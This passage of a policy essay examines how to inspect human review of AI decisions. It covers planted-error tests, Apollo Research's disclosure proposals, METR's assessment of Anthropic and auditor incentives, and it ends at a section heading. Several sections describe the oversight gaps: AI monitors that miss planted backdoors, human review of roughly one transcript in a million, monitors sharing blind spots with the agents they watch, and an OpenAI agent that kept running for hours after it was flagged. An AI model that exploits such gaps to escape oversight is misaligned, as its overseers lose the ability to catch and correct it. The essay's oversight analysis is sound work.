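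This result also affects how an inspector should interpret a missed error. A recruiter may notice that the software marks down women who have taken maternity leave and approve its list anyway, because she thinks her employer wants it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, write that catching errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the reviewer can recognise them, and whether she has an effective way to intervene. A planted-error test alone doesn't distinguish between these causes. The Polish advisers whose managers had banned changes would have failed it even if they had spotted every error.

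For a law on reserved decisions, however, it may not matter much why the review failed. The AI's recommendation took effect whether the reviewer didn't look, didn't understand or didn't dare to object. The inspector still needs to know the reason to choose a remedy, since more training doesn't help reviewers whose manager forbids them to use it.

### Testing people who approve the work of AI agents

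In November 2026 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, proposed planted-error tests for the companies that develop the most advanced AI. Its report, by Pistillo and colleagues, recommends that the US government set a standard for what these companies disclose about the work they hand to AI agents.

Under one of the proposed measures, a company would plant flaws across the work of its AI agents and report the share that gets past all of its checks. A flaw could be a change to a program that contains a back door, a hidden way in for an intruder. At these companies, other AI systems usually monitor the agents' work first and pass suspicious cases to people. Suppose a company plants 100 flaws. If the monitors flag 70 and the human reviewers recognise 80 per cent of those, the company catches 56 and misses 44. The reviewers' score of 80 per cent would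 overstate how many flaws the company catches, because it leaves out the 30 that the monitors overlooked.

Another measure tests human review of decisions that the company reserves for people, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. An agent would submit deliberately flawed proposals, and the company would report how many its staff rejected. Pistillo and colleagues cite the experiment with Claude's coin-flip preferences as a reason not to assume that a human's approval reflects real review.

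Apollo has planted failures in real records of agents' work to test AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the report, no company has published a comparable test of the people who take over from the monitors. Anthropic says it did not evaluate its human review step extensively, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. Apollo may benefit from a rule that makes companies buy more testing, but the two companies' own statements support its claim that this gap exists.

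Large training runs and model releases are rare, so this measure is harder to apply than the one for everyday work. A senior manager who approves six releases a year will remember every proposal and may discuss each one with a dozen colleagues. A flawed seventh proposal would soon attract attention, so its discovery would show little about how carefully the manager had read the other six.

### Limits of planted errors

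An inspectorate can invent a benefit applicant among a thousand strangers, but a manager at the retail chain with forty names to review may notice an employee he has never heard of. Using a real cashier would avoid this, but she could lose her job if the manager approved her dismissal and the inspectorate failed to stop the letter. A planted back door could likewise end up in a company's working software. Testers therefore need a reliable way to withdraw each case, and they should avoid decisions that take effect as soon as someone approves them. Planted errors also take up time that the reviewer could have spent on real people. A benefits official who spends five minutes on each of ten planted files loses fifty minutes.

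Reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test, and Pistillo and colleagues conclude that such tests plausibly overstate how many errors people catch in ordinary work. A good score is therefore weaker evidence than a bad one. If an official misses eight out of ten errors in a week when she knows inspectors are testing her, she is unlikely to do better when nobody is testing her. Companies that run their own tests can also plant obvious mistakes, such as a birth date in 2091, and report a high catch rate.

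Subtle errors are harder to plant because the testers must be sure they are errors. Two experienced personnel managers may disagree about whether to dismiss a cashier with poor sales and good customer ratings. If the software recommends dismissal and the reviewer agrees, the testers cannot mark that as wrong. Planted errors therefore mainly show whether a reviewer reads the files and checks the facts. They show much less about whether she uses her own judgement when reasonable people differ, which may be where the AI has the most influence.

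A test also measures the reviewer's attention only when the test is run, and attention tends to fade as systems improve. As the EDPS recounts, Lisanne Bainbridge observed in 1983 that engineers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and intervene, had been watching a television programme on her phone.

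An official who reviews 96 files a day sees about five errors a day if the AI is wrong in 5 per cent of them. At an error rate of 0.5 per cent she sees one every two days, and at 0.05 per cent about one a month. She would find it hard to read the 900th correct file as carefully as the first. Planting two errors a day would give her a reason to keep looking. Her score would be accurate while the planting continued, but the agency couldn't assume she would stay as attentive after it stopped.

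## Measuring delegation inside AI companies

Companies that develop AI have handed over more of their own work to it than most other organisations have, and some publish figures on how much. Outsiders have to rely on evidence from inside the companies because they can't calculate these figures from the products on sale. Public benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do, don't show how much AI speeds up AI development either, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out.

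### Work, review and decisions

Suppose a researcher at an AI company wants to know whether a new collection of texts would improve a model. One AI agent writes the program for the experiment, another checks it for mistakes, and the researcher decides whether to spend $2 million on computing time for a full run. Pistillo and colleagues would count this as delegating work and review but not decision-making. They also distinguish decisions that set direction, such as choosing which questions to study, from decisions that authorise costly or hard-to-reverse steps, such as releasing a model.

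Companies have delegated these functions at different speeds. By November 2026, Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, and at both Anthropic and OpenAI, other AI systems did most of the work of monitoring agents. People still set the broad direction and made the most consequential decisions. In one recent Anthropic project, however, the agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful role left for a person was setting the direction.

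Delegating review can also weaken people's control over decisions they still make. If the researcher knows only what the checking agent told her about the program, she has formal authority over the $2 million but perhaps little real authority.

The companies have a strong reason to delegate more. Anthropic reports that Claude spends about 80 per cent of its working sessions waiting for a person to respond, so a ten-hour session would take about two hours without the waiting.

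### What "AI leads" means

The research organisation Epoch AI grades tasks in AI research and development on a scale of six automation levels, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with full autonomy. At AL3 "AI collaborates", meaning agents do large parts of a task under close direction while people make the choices and fit the parts together. At AL4 "AI leads", meaning agents do most of the task from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve.

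Anthropic estimates that more than 90 per cent of its AI research and development is at AL3 or above. Claude led 26 per cent of that work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. The company published the August figure in September, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

Anthropic classified its own work. An outsider repeating the exercise would have to decide whether to count tasks or hours. If a team spent two hours of a week fixing a program, one drawing a chart and 37 designing an experiment, and AI led the first two tasks, AI would have led 67 per cent of the tasks but only 7.5 per cent of the hours. If Anthropic used the same method in February and August, the increase is more informative than either figure alone, since a flaw in the method would affect both. But about two-thirds of the work was at AL3, the level just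 below "AI leads", so slightly looser supervision could move a lot of it into that category.

The level also doesn't show whether people examine the output they approve. They can rubber-stamp it at AL3 too, so the share of decisions Anthropic has really delegated could be higher or lower than 26 per cent. Pistillo and colleagues write in their summary that the increase means companies are increasingly handing over decisions such as safety assessments. In their review of the evidence, they are more cautious and find that humans still control those decisions.

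An average can also hide a project that nobody is directing. Suppose each line of research has five tasks, from choosing the question to interpreting the results.

1. If AI leads 26 per cent of tasks, scattered at random, the chance that it leads all five in one line of research is 0.26^5, or about 0.1 per cent.
2. If the same tasks are concentrated in certain projects, AI could lead every task in 26 per cent of them.

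Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report the level of delegation for each type of task and to flag any line of research in which AI leads every type of task.

### Agent workdays at OpenAI

OpenAI instead reports a ratio of agent to human work. In November 2026, its research organisation used 5.7 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour, so agents accounted for 85 per cent of all workdays (5.7 ÷ 6.7).

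An agent that spends a day on a failed experiment adds as much to this ratio as one that makes a discovery. A few large projects can also dominate the ratio. OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. If they all worked throughout, that is 110,000 eight-hour agent workdays. A research organisation of 1,000 people works about 20,000 days in a month, so this project alone would raise its monthly ratio by 5.5 while hardly changing how many of its other decisions AI made.

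One person working full-time would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read the text the agents produced. Nobody had to read it, because a computer could verify the proof. A result can therefore have been checked even if nobody has read the transcript. There is no such automatic check for a recommendation to release a model.

### Fifty transcripts a week

Anthropic's AI monitors read transcripts of what its agents do and flag suspicious ones. The company doesn't report the total number of transcripts, but Pistillo and colleagues worked it out from other figures it has published:

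1. The monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, which is one or two in every thousand.
2. The total is therefore between 50 million and 100 million a week.
3. People review about 50 of the flagged transcripts, after AI systems have filtered and summarised them.
4. That is between one in a million and one in two million of all transcripts, or 0.00005 to 0.0001 per cent.

For OpenAI, they infer that between 0.001 and 0.01 per cent of agents' coding sessions reach human review. This figure covers coding sessions passed on for review, while Anthropic's covers transcripts that people reviewed on its most-used internal platform, so the difference between them does not show that OpenAI is at least ten times as careful.

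Both figures also leave out ordinary checking by colleagues. An engineer who reads Claude's program before using it has reviewed it, but she isn't part of the safety team that examines flagged transcripts. People may therefore examine more than 0.01 per cent of the agents' work, but the figures show that they can't be monitoring most of it for dangerous behaviour.

Reviewers also learn little from the 50 transcripts about what the monitors miss, because all 50 come from cases the monitors flagged. Choosing 50 at random each week wouldn't help much either. If one transcript in 10,000 contained a serious problem that the monitors had missed, reviewers would find one about every 200 weeks. For rare problems, planting errors and counting how many the monitors miss is a much faster test.

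The number of reviewers matters most when something goes wrong. If an incident produced 5,000 extra flags, people would need 100 weeks to review them at 50 a week. Anthropic could presumably speed up in an emergency, but nobody outside the company knows by how much.

### Other things companies could count

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose metrics for AI companies, several of which directly concern delegation. They want to track the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight a company's research needs and how much it gets.

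The most relevant metric is the use of AI in high-stakes decisions. A company could record, for example, whether AI helped decide whether to release a model. But someone has to define "high-stakes", and the record may omit AI's influence on earlier steps. If agents chose the safety tests and wrote up the results, a human committee could approve the release without consulting any AI when it made the decision. The analysts who worked with Claude Code would probably have left the agent out of such a record while believing it was accurate.

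Companies could also measure how researchers spend their time. Suppose a researcher spent ten hours a week checking agents' code last year and spends four this year, while the amount of code has tripled. She now spends about 13 per cent as much time on each line. This drop is a useful warning, but better tools may have made her checking faster. Detailed time records would also intrude on her privacy.

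A permission list sets out what AI agents may do without asking. An inspector can compare it with the software's settings, so it is nearly as easy to check as a guard on a machine. But the inspector would not learn from the list whether a researcher approves every request. For example, an agent may need permission for any experiment that costs more than $10,000 and get it within two seconds each time.

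Spending shares are convenient because a company's accountants already record them. If a company spends $400 million on researchers and $1.6 billion on computing, capital accounts for 80 per cent of its research spending. That share could rise because AI is replacing researchers. It would also rise, to 90 per cent, if the company spent another $2 billion on chips to train a larger model while the same people made all the same decisions.

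Chan and colleagues recommend using several metrics together. If AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while reviewers found more defects in its work, that would be more worrying than either change alone. They suggest that companies report sensitive figures to governments in confidence, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Such totals would protect individual companies' secrets, but an inspector couldn't use them to decide which company to visit.

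### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). With the same total staff time, labour inspectors who each make four visits a week could visit 110 cafés.

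METR saw much that outsiders normally can't. Its list, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), includes test scores for unreleased models, measurements from several stages of training, and forecasts for a future model. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds staffing data and employee surveys. METR also learned when each model became available to most employees, which Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) considers one of the most useful facts in the assessment. A model may spend months helping to build its successor before the public hears of it, if it ever does. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9, according to Mowshowitz.

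The estimate comes from an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 Anthropic's models have improved on it 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR judged overall that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

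METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below 50 per cent. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive also has a reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, which adds to the acceleration. The paper uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Doubling labour alone then makes progress 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast, while doubling both makes it twice as fast. If Anthropic doubled both, AI labour alone would therefore explain less than half of the increase. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration, but this does not rule out an effect from computing power used for experiments.

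Whichever share is right, faster research does not show that people have delegated decisions to AI. If Claude writes programs in minutes that used to take days, research can go twice as fast while people still choose every experiment. A company could also let AI choose all its experiments and make slower progress because the AI chose badly. METR's closest finding on delegation is that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. That finding is about AI's abilities, so finding out how often Anthropic's researchers approve an agent's proposal without examining it would take a separate investigation.

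### What METR could not publish

Anthropic had the right to redact any information that was not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted evidence included important intermediate measurements, estimates of how much training methods had improved, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

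According to METR, much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other researchers might therefore have drawn a different conclusion, but they can't check. Companies don't always redact this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and apart from the redactions it points out, the companies removed almost nothing that mattered to its conclusions. That report dealt with the risk of agents acting against their developers' wishes, so it probably needed fewer details about how to train a better model.

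Anthropic also dropped one planned check halfway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR was going to examine how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to report regularly on three things, including computing power, so METR's work would have let an outsider check one of the company's own measures.

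METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it received free use of Claude, mostly for analysing data. One member of its team discussed a job with Anthropic during this period and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. The surgeons who certified children's ages in the 1830s had a similar conflict of interest with the mill owners.

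In the summer, METR (2026) wrote a summary for an assessment of the model Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. METR's position had improved by the autumn, when it had sole control of its methods and conclusions.

### Two versions of a risk report

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". METR also read the private version. Brinsa explains that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", which the public version did not indicate. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would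 have been more informative.

The public statement could still have been true. METR's confidence interval is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and Anthropic's own estimate was below 2. The public version misled readers mainly about how sure the company was. The shirt factory's two registers differed far more.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic has announced that it may soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks the company seems to have crossed that threshold already.

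METR (2026) had already found a simpler mistake in Anthropic's February risk report. The company had surveyed staff about their use of its models and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also criticised the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions. It accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since. One miscounted answer matters much more in a small survey than in a large one, and readers of a published summary cannot detect it.

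### Trade secrets and an inspector's powers

Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because measurements of which training methods work best could save a competitor months of experiments, whereas a furniture workshop's rivals gain nothing from learning that its dust extractors are faulty. Publishing such measurements might also speed up the race that worries METR. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the assessment at all.

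Readers can't tell, though, whether a redaction hides a training method or an embarrassing fact. Labour inspectors also see trade secrets, which Article 15 of Convention No. 81 forbids them to reveal, even after they leave the job. Secrecy weakens labour inspection less because an inspector can take an employer to court without publishing the factory's methods. METR cannot fine Anthropic or order it to do anything, so its influence depends almost entirely on what it can publish.

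| | Labour inspector under Convention No. 81 | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Without notice, by legal right | By agreement with the company |
| Records | Can demand those that national law requires | Saw many internal records, but Anthropic could refuse requests |
| Tests | Can carry out any she considers necessary | Did not ask to try the unreleased models |
| Scope | The company cannot limit it | Anthropic dropped one planned check |
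| After the visit | Can start legal proceedings | Published its conclusions, with redactions |

METR had some advantages over a labour inspector. No labour law requires a company to keep forecasts of its next model's test scores, so an inspector might have had no right to see them. Inspectors also seldom have eleven weeks for one employer, or colleagues who can interpret the data. A company that invites evaluators may show them more than the law could force it to, particularly if it wants the public to believe its figures.

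Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several organisations verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor its published measures, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Using several organisations would make it harder for Anthropic to replace a critical evaluator without anyone noticing, and two of them could measure the same thing separately and compare results. But a competitor that doesn't want its figures checked can choose not to invite evaluators.

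## What an inspection system for AI delegation would need

METR had inside access to Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it. A law could give inspectors that access without a company's consent, but they would still need a rule whose breach they could prove and records that the company could not alter. They would also need to be paid by someone other than the companies they inspect.

### Four rules for one benefits office

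In the earlier example of the benefits agency, one official signs 1,000 AI recommendations a day, although studying every file would take eleven officials. If each official costs $40,000 a year, the agency saves $400,000 a year by employing only one.

A legislature could require that only a human official may refuse a benefit. An inspector could then easily prove a breach if the software sent out refusals by itself. The agency can avoid this by having an official sign every decision. It can also change what it calls a refusal. If the software returns 300 applications as "incomplete", the agency has not formally refused them, but 300 families still go without the money. The rule should therefore cover any step that leaves an applicant unpaid, whatever the agency calls it. Even then, the inspector can check only who signed the decision, not whether that person actually made it.

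An inspector could check compliance with a minimum review time of five minutes a file. The official could get round the rule by opening several files at once, but the inspector could detect this from the number of reviews completed. Fitting 1,000 five-minute reviews into one working day would require having more than ten files open at a time, on average.

If the law counts only one open file at a time, the agency would have to employ eleven officials or falsify its log. Even then, the officials could let the clock run while they talk to each other. Five minutes is also more than a renewal with no changes needs, and too little to check a self-employed applicant's accounts.

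An inspector can check a cap of 96 files a day for each official by dividing the number of decisions made each day by the number of reviewers on the payroll, without measuring reading times. The cap also removes most of the agency's reason to rubber-stamp. An official who spends thirty seconds on each of her 96 files finishes in 48 minutes, but the agency has already hired eleven people to meet the cap and saves nothing unless it gives them other work.

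The agency could register its receptionist and accountants as reviewers and have each of them click through 96 files before starting their real jobs. A better cap would allow twelve files for each hour scheduled for review. An inspector who finds a reviewer at the reception desk during those hours has found a breach, much as if she had found a machinist working outside the posted hours. The rule should also count applicants instead of files, or the agency could merge a family's four applications into one file.

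The remaining option is to make the agency prove that a person reviewed the application, and to treat a refusal as the AI's decision if it can't. Written reasons would be poor proof, because an AI can write 1,000 sets of them overnight. It would be better proof if the official could explain the reasons to an inspector without notes, or scored well in a planted-error test. This rule is hardest on small organisations that review carefully but keep few records, so a legislature might apply it only to large organisations.

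The cap and the duty to prove review work best together, since the cap makes the agency pay for enough time and the tests show whether officials use it. A cap would achieve nothing for the forty dismissals at the retail chain, because the manager could have studied all the files in a morning. An inspector there would have to rely on the duty to prove review.

Under the deterrence condition, the fine would have to exceed $13 million to outweigh savings of $400,000 a year, given a 5 per cent chance of a visit and a 60 per cent detection rate. For breaches of a cap, which are very easy to find, about $8 million might be enough. But fining a public agency mostly moves money from one public budget to another. It would make more sense to void refusals if the agency can't prove that a person reviewed them, and to make it pay the applicants until a person has looked at their files.

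The main objection to all four rules is that the agency could spend $400,000 a year on reviewers who make the decisions worse, as people sometimes do when the AI is better than they are. That is a good reason to keep the list of reserved decisions short, but a weaker reason to have no list, because people may want a human to answer for some decisions even if software would make slightly fewer mistakes.

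AI companies have barely started to list which decisions in their own work should be reserved for humans. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic is considering a requirement for "human review and approval of certain decisions" but has not specified which. They suggest reserving decisions about large training runs, model releases and any weakening of the oversight of AI agents. They also want companies to report every case in which an agent made a reserved decision anyway.

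Agents that act without waiting for approval need a different limit, one on how long they can continue before somebody stops them. In one case at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the agent. An inspector could use the times in the log to check whether a company had kept within a maximum delay, although the company could comply by stopping agents automatically and restarting them without anyone reviewing what they had done.

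### Sealed approval records

Most of these rules depend on a record of who approved what and when. The agency should not be able to change this record after it learns that an inspector is coming.

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, designed such a record for weapons. They wrote for ICRAC, a group of researchers that campaigns for the control of military robots. A remotely operated weapon that finds and tracks targets may need only a change of software to start firing by itself. They considered it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon's software has no such option, so they proposed to prove afterwards that a human had ordered each attack:

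1. The operator and the commander have personal codes, possibly stored in physical keys that the weapon needs in order to work.
2. The control console records what the operator saw, the commands she gave and a video of her hands on the controls.
3. The state keeps this recording. A "glass box", a device whose design is public, calculates a digital fingerprint of the recording and stores it with the time of the order.
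4. Another glass box on the weapon records when it fired and receives the fingerprint from the console.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation regularly collect the fingerprints, which reveal nothing about the attacks.
6. If anyone suspects that a weapon acted by itself, the state produces the recording. The inspectors check that it matches the fingerprint and that the order came before the shot.

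A state that claimed to have lost a recording would look suspicious, because the inspectors would hold the recording's fingerprint. A shot with no matching fingerprint would look even more suspicious.

A benefits agency could use a simpler version. The record of each decision would contain the AI's recommendation, the pages the official opened and what she decided, and the inspectorate would receive only its fingerprint. Cost is no obstacle to sealing the records this way. A common type of fingerprint takes up 32 bytes, so 1,000 decisions a day would come to about 8 megabytes a year, roughly the size of a few photographs.

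Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is also difficult to prove that a particular person gave an order, since an official can lend a colleague her key. And the recording can't show whether the operator was paying attention, because a video of a hand on a button looks the same whether she has studied the target or presses whenever the machine prompts her. Gubrud and Altmann noticed this problem in a US defence department directive, which relied on a human operator to "select" targets. They asked whether an operator with only one group of targets on the screen could simply say "Go".

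They proposed a stricter rule that the commander must have enough information to judge the attack without relying on the machine's assessment, or else hold fire. Under a similar rule, officials at a benefits agency would have to study the original application without the AI's summary or recommendation, which would cancel most of the time the AI saves.

The agency could apply the strict rule to a sample. In 50 of the 1,000 files, the software would hide its recommendation until the official had entered her own decision and the system had sealed it. With eleven officials, this would take each of them about 23 minutes a day. The sample would show whether officials can judge a file themselves, and how often they disagree with the AI when they haven't seen its recommendation. But they would know which files were in the sample, so the inspectorate would still need planted errors to find out how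 carefully they read the rest.

Staff may object to such detailed records because a manager could use them to rank officials by speed. The law could prohibit using them for pay or discipline, and the agency could encrypt them so that opening them required both an inspector and a staff representative. Officials might also come to value the records. If an applicant suffers because nobody read her file, the record would show that the agency had given the official 29 seconds for it.

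### Logs outside the building

The benefits agency may rent its software from one company, which runs it in a second company's data centre and sends each application for benefits to a third company's AI model. All three companies keep some records, at least for billing, and have less reason than the agency to falsify them.

Suppose an agency declares that its AI only summarises applications. The model provider's records show 1,000 requests on Monday night, each with about 3,000 words of text and a one-word answer. One word is too short for a summary, so the inspector can conclude that the AI was giving verdicts. She doesn't need to read an application or find out how the model works. If the agency instead asks for a 200-word summary that ends with a recommendation, she has to read some of the answers, because their length no longer shows that the AI is giving verdicts.

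Providers will object that their records contain trade secrets and their customers' personal data. Inspectors could meet much of this objection by starting with only the number, time and length of requests. Regulators have also gained access to other industries despite secrecy. Kwon and Casper note that US nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data, and that drug companies must submit detailed trial plans to the regulator before testing. Permanent inspectors would be practical at a few large AI companies, but not at every haulage company that uses AI to screen job applicants.

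Outside records also have gaps. Some providers delete requests soon after answering them, and an agency that runs a freely available model on its own computers has no outside provider to keep records. If an official consults a chatbot on her own phone, the agency's suppliers would have no record of it either. Inspectors could demand access to staff's private accounts, but most breaches would not justify such a serious intrusion.

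A provider may also be in another country, where the inspector has no powers. A government can partly solve this by buying AI services only from companies that agree to open the relevant records, but it has less influence over what private employers buy.

### How many inspectors, and with what skills

Most inspectors would need to be able to search a database, interview staff and recognise an implausible answer. They wouldn't need expertise in machine learning to compare payrolls with decision counts, and they could call on a small group of specialists for difficult cases.

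Suppose 20,000 employers and agencies use AI for reserved decisions, and a government wants to visit 5 per cent of them each year.

1. That is 1,000 inspections a year.
2. If three inspectors spend two weeks on each, an inspection takes six weeks of work.
3. The total is 6,000 weeks. At 46 working weeks a year, the government needs about 130 inspectors.

METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 27 weeks of work. If every inspection took that much work, the same programme would need about 600 people. The United States has about 1,720 safety inspectors and could plausibly find 130 more, but probably not 600 who understand how AI companies train their models. People with that knowledge can usually earn far more at those companies than in government. A government could pay its few specialists on a separate scale, although other civil servants may resent it.

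Inspectors will also need AI, since nobody can read millions of log entries. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 in computing credits, as much as OSHA spends on more than a hundred average inspections. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that OpenAI donated the credits and that METR used a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. This creates a conflict of interest, and Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI monitors may also share blind spots with the agents they oversee. An inspectorate should therefore have enough money to buy its AI from a competitor of the company it is inspecting.

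### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A government that can't hire enough inspectors may let private auditors do part of the work. The Indian state of Gujarat has done this for pollution since 1996. Factories with a high potential to pollute must submit a yearly audit, and each factory chooses and pays its own auditor. The average price of an audit was lower than the estimated cost of taking all the required measurements, so some auditors evidently weren't taking them all.

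Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. They included all 473 factories in two industrial regions that had to submit this type of audit. Half of them, chosen at random, got a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
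2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without notice.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit, many of them just below it, where they would attract little attention. The new system reduced false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came mainly from their incentives rather than from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

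The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest factories improved most. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so these had the most to lose from an honest report.

The researchers introduced the four parts as a package, so the experiment can't show which of them was responsible. There is some weaker evidence that the accuracy payments helped in the second year. The old system already had rules against corruption. An audit team could take on at most 15 factories a year, an audit firm could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and auditors who submitted false reports could lose their certification. Even with these rules, an auditor could lose a customer by reporting honestly.

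Repeat checks are harder to apply to AI delegation. A second engineer can measure the same chimney two weeks later, but a second auditor cannot go back and watch how officials reviewed last month's files. She can instead plant her own errors in the same department. If the first auditor reported that officials catch 80 per cent of planted errors, and the second plants a few hundred and finds that they catch only 30 per cent, either the first auditor's test was too easy or the department had prepared for it.

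### The new laws on private verifiers

Senate Bill 813, one of two laws on AI auditors that California adopted on 9 September 2026, creates "independent verification organisations", private bodies that assess the risks of AI systems. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until the start of 2028 to set criteria for choosing these bodies and procedures for removing them. Companies don't have to use a verifier, but those that do may pay it market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the framework as voluntary and flexible.

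In Gujarat, auditors had a reason to report favourable results even without a contract that rewarded them, because they knew that factories could hire someone else the next year. A Californian AI company can also switch verifiers, or stop commissioning assessments altogether. The state's power to remove a dishonest verifier should help, but Gujarat had that power too. The law does give companies a reason to choose a credible verifier, because if someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court may consider an assessment that followed the state's standards, though the assessment isn't decisive.

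The companion law creates a public register of AI auditors by 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell audits of the controls that companies need to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not seek or negotiate a job with a company while auditing it. The METR team member who discussed a job with Anthropic during the assessment would have broken this rule if it had applied. The legislature dropped an earlier provision that would also have banned auditors from taking such a job for twelve months after the audit. Without a waiting period, an auditor can still hope that a favourable report will lead to a job offer soon afterwards.

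Running a register costs money before any inspection takes place. The state agency estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing reports that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill as premature, arguing that AI auditing has no objective standards for judging an auditor's competence. The objection has some force for delegation, since two competent auditors could disagree about whether a manager really reviewed forty files. A standard could begin with how many files an official approved in a day and how many planted errors she caught, because auditors should agree on those numbers.

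In July 2026, a bipartisan group in Congress introduced a stricter bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would require developers that spend at least $1 billion on AI over three years and have revenue above $50 million to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor would check whether the developer follows its own published safety rules, and neither could have a financial interest in the other. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also face continuing assessments by government-licensed verifiers.

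A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected against catastrophic risks. It could defend itself by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended a remedy that would have worked, but the company had not acted. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, praises the bill for licensing competing verifiers and holding them to account for their results. Competition could produce better methods, but it also produced the cheap audits in Gujarat. Losing a licence would be a real threat only if failures came to light, and catastrophes are rare enough that a lenient verifier could stay in business for years.

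According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, the bill would also allow emergency orders against dangerous models and override some state laws on transparency and auditing. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two House committees on 23 July. Congress moved slowly on AI in general. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

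Neither the Californian laws nor the federal bill would do much about the benefits agency or the retail chain. The federal bill deals with catastrophic risks, using the same thresholds as California's law on whistleblowers at AI companies. Pistillo and colleagues find that existing and proposed rules mostly don't require even AI companies to give specific information about how much work they delegate to AI. The Californian agency that will select the verifiers has recommended making companies report levels of automation, but that is not yet law.

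A legislature following Gujarat's successful arrangement could charge all covered companies a fee and let the inspectorate assign their auditors. Random assignment should work well for hiring software, where many firms can learn to do the audits. If only three organisations can examine a leading AI developer, choosing one at random makes less difference, and a fixed rotation with repeat checks by the other two may be more useful.

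### How the ILO supervises states

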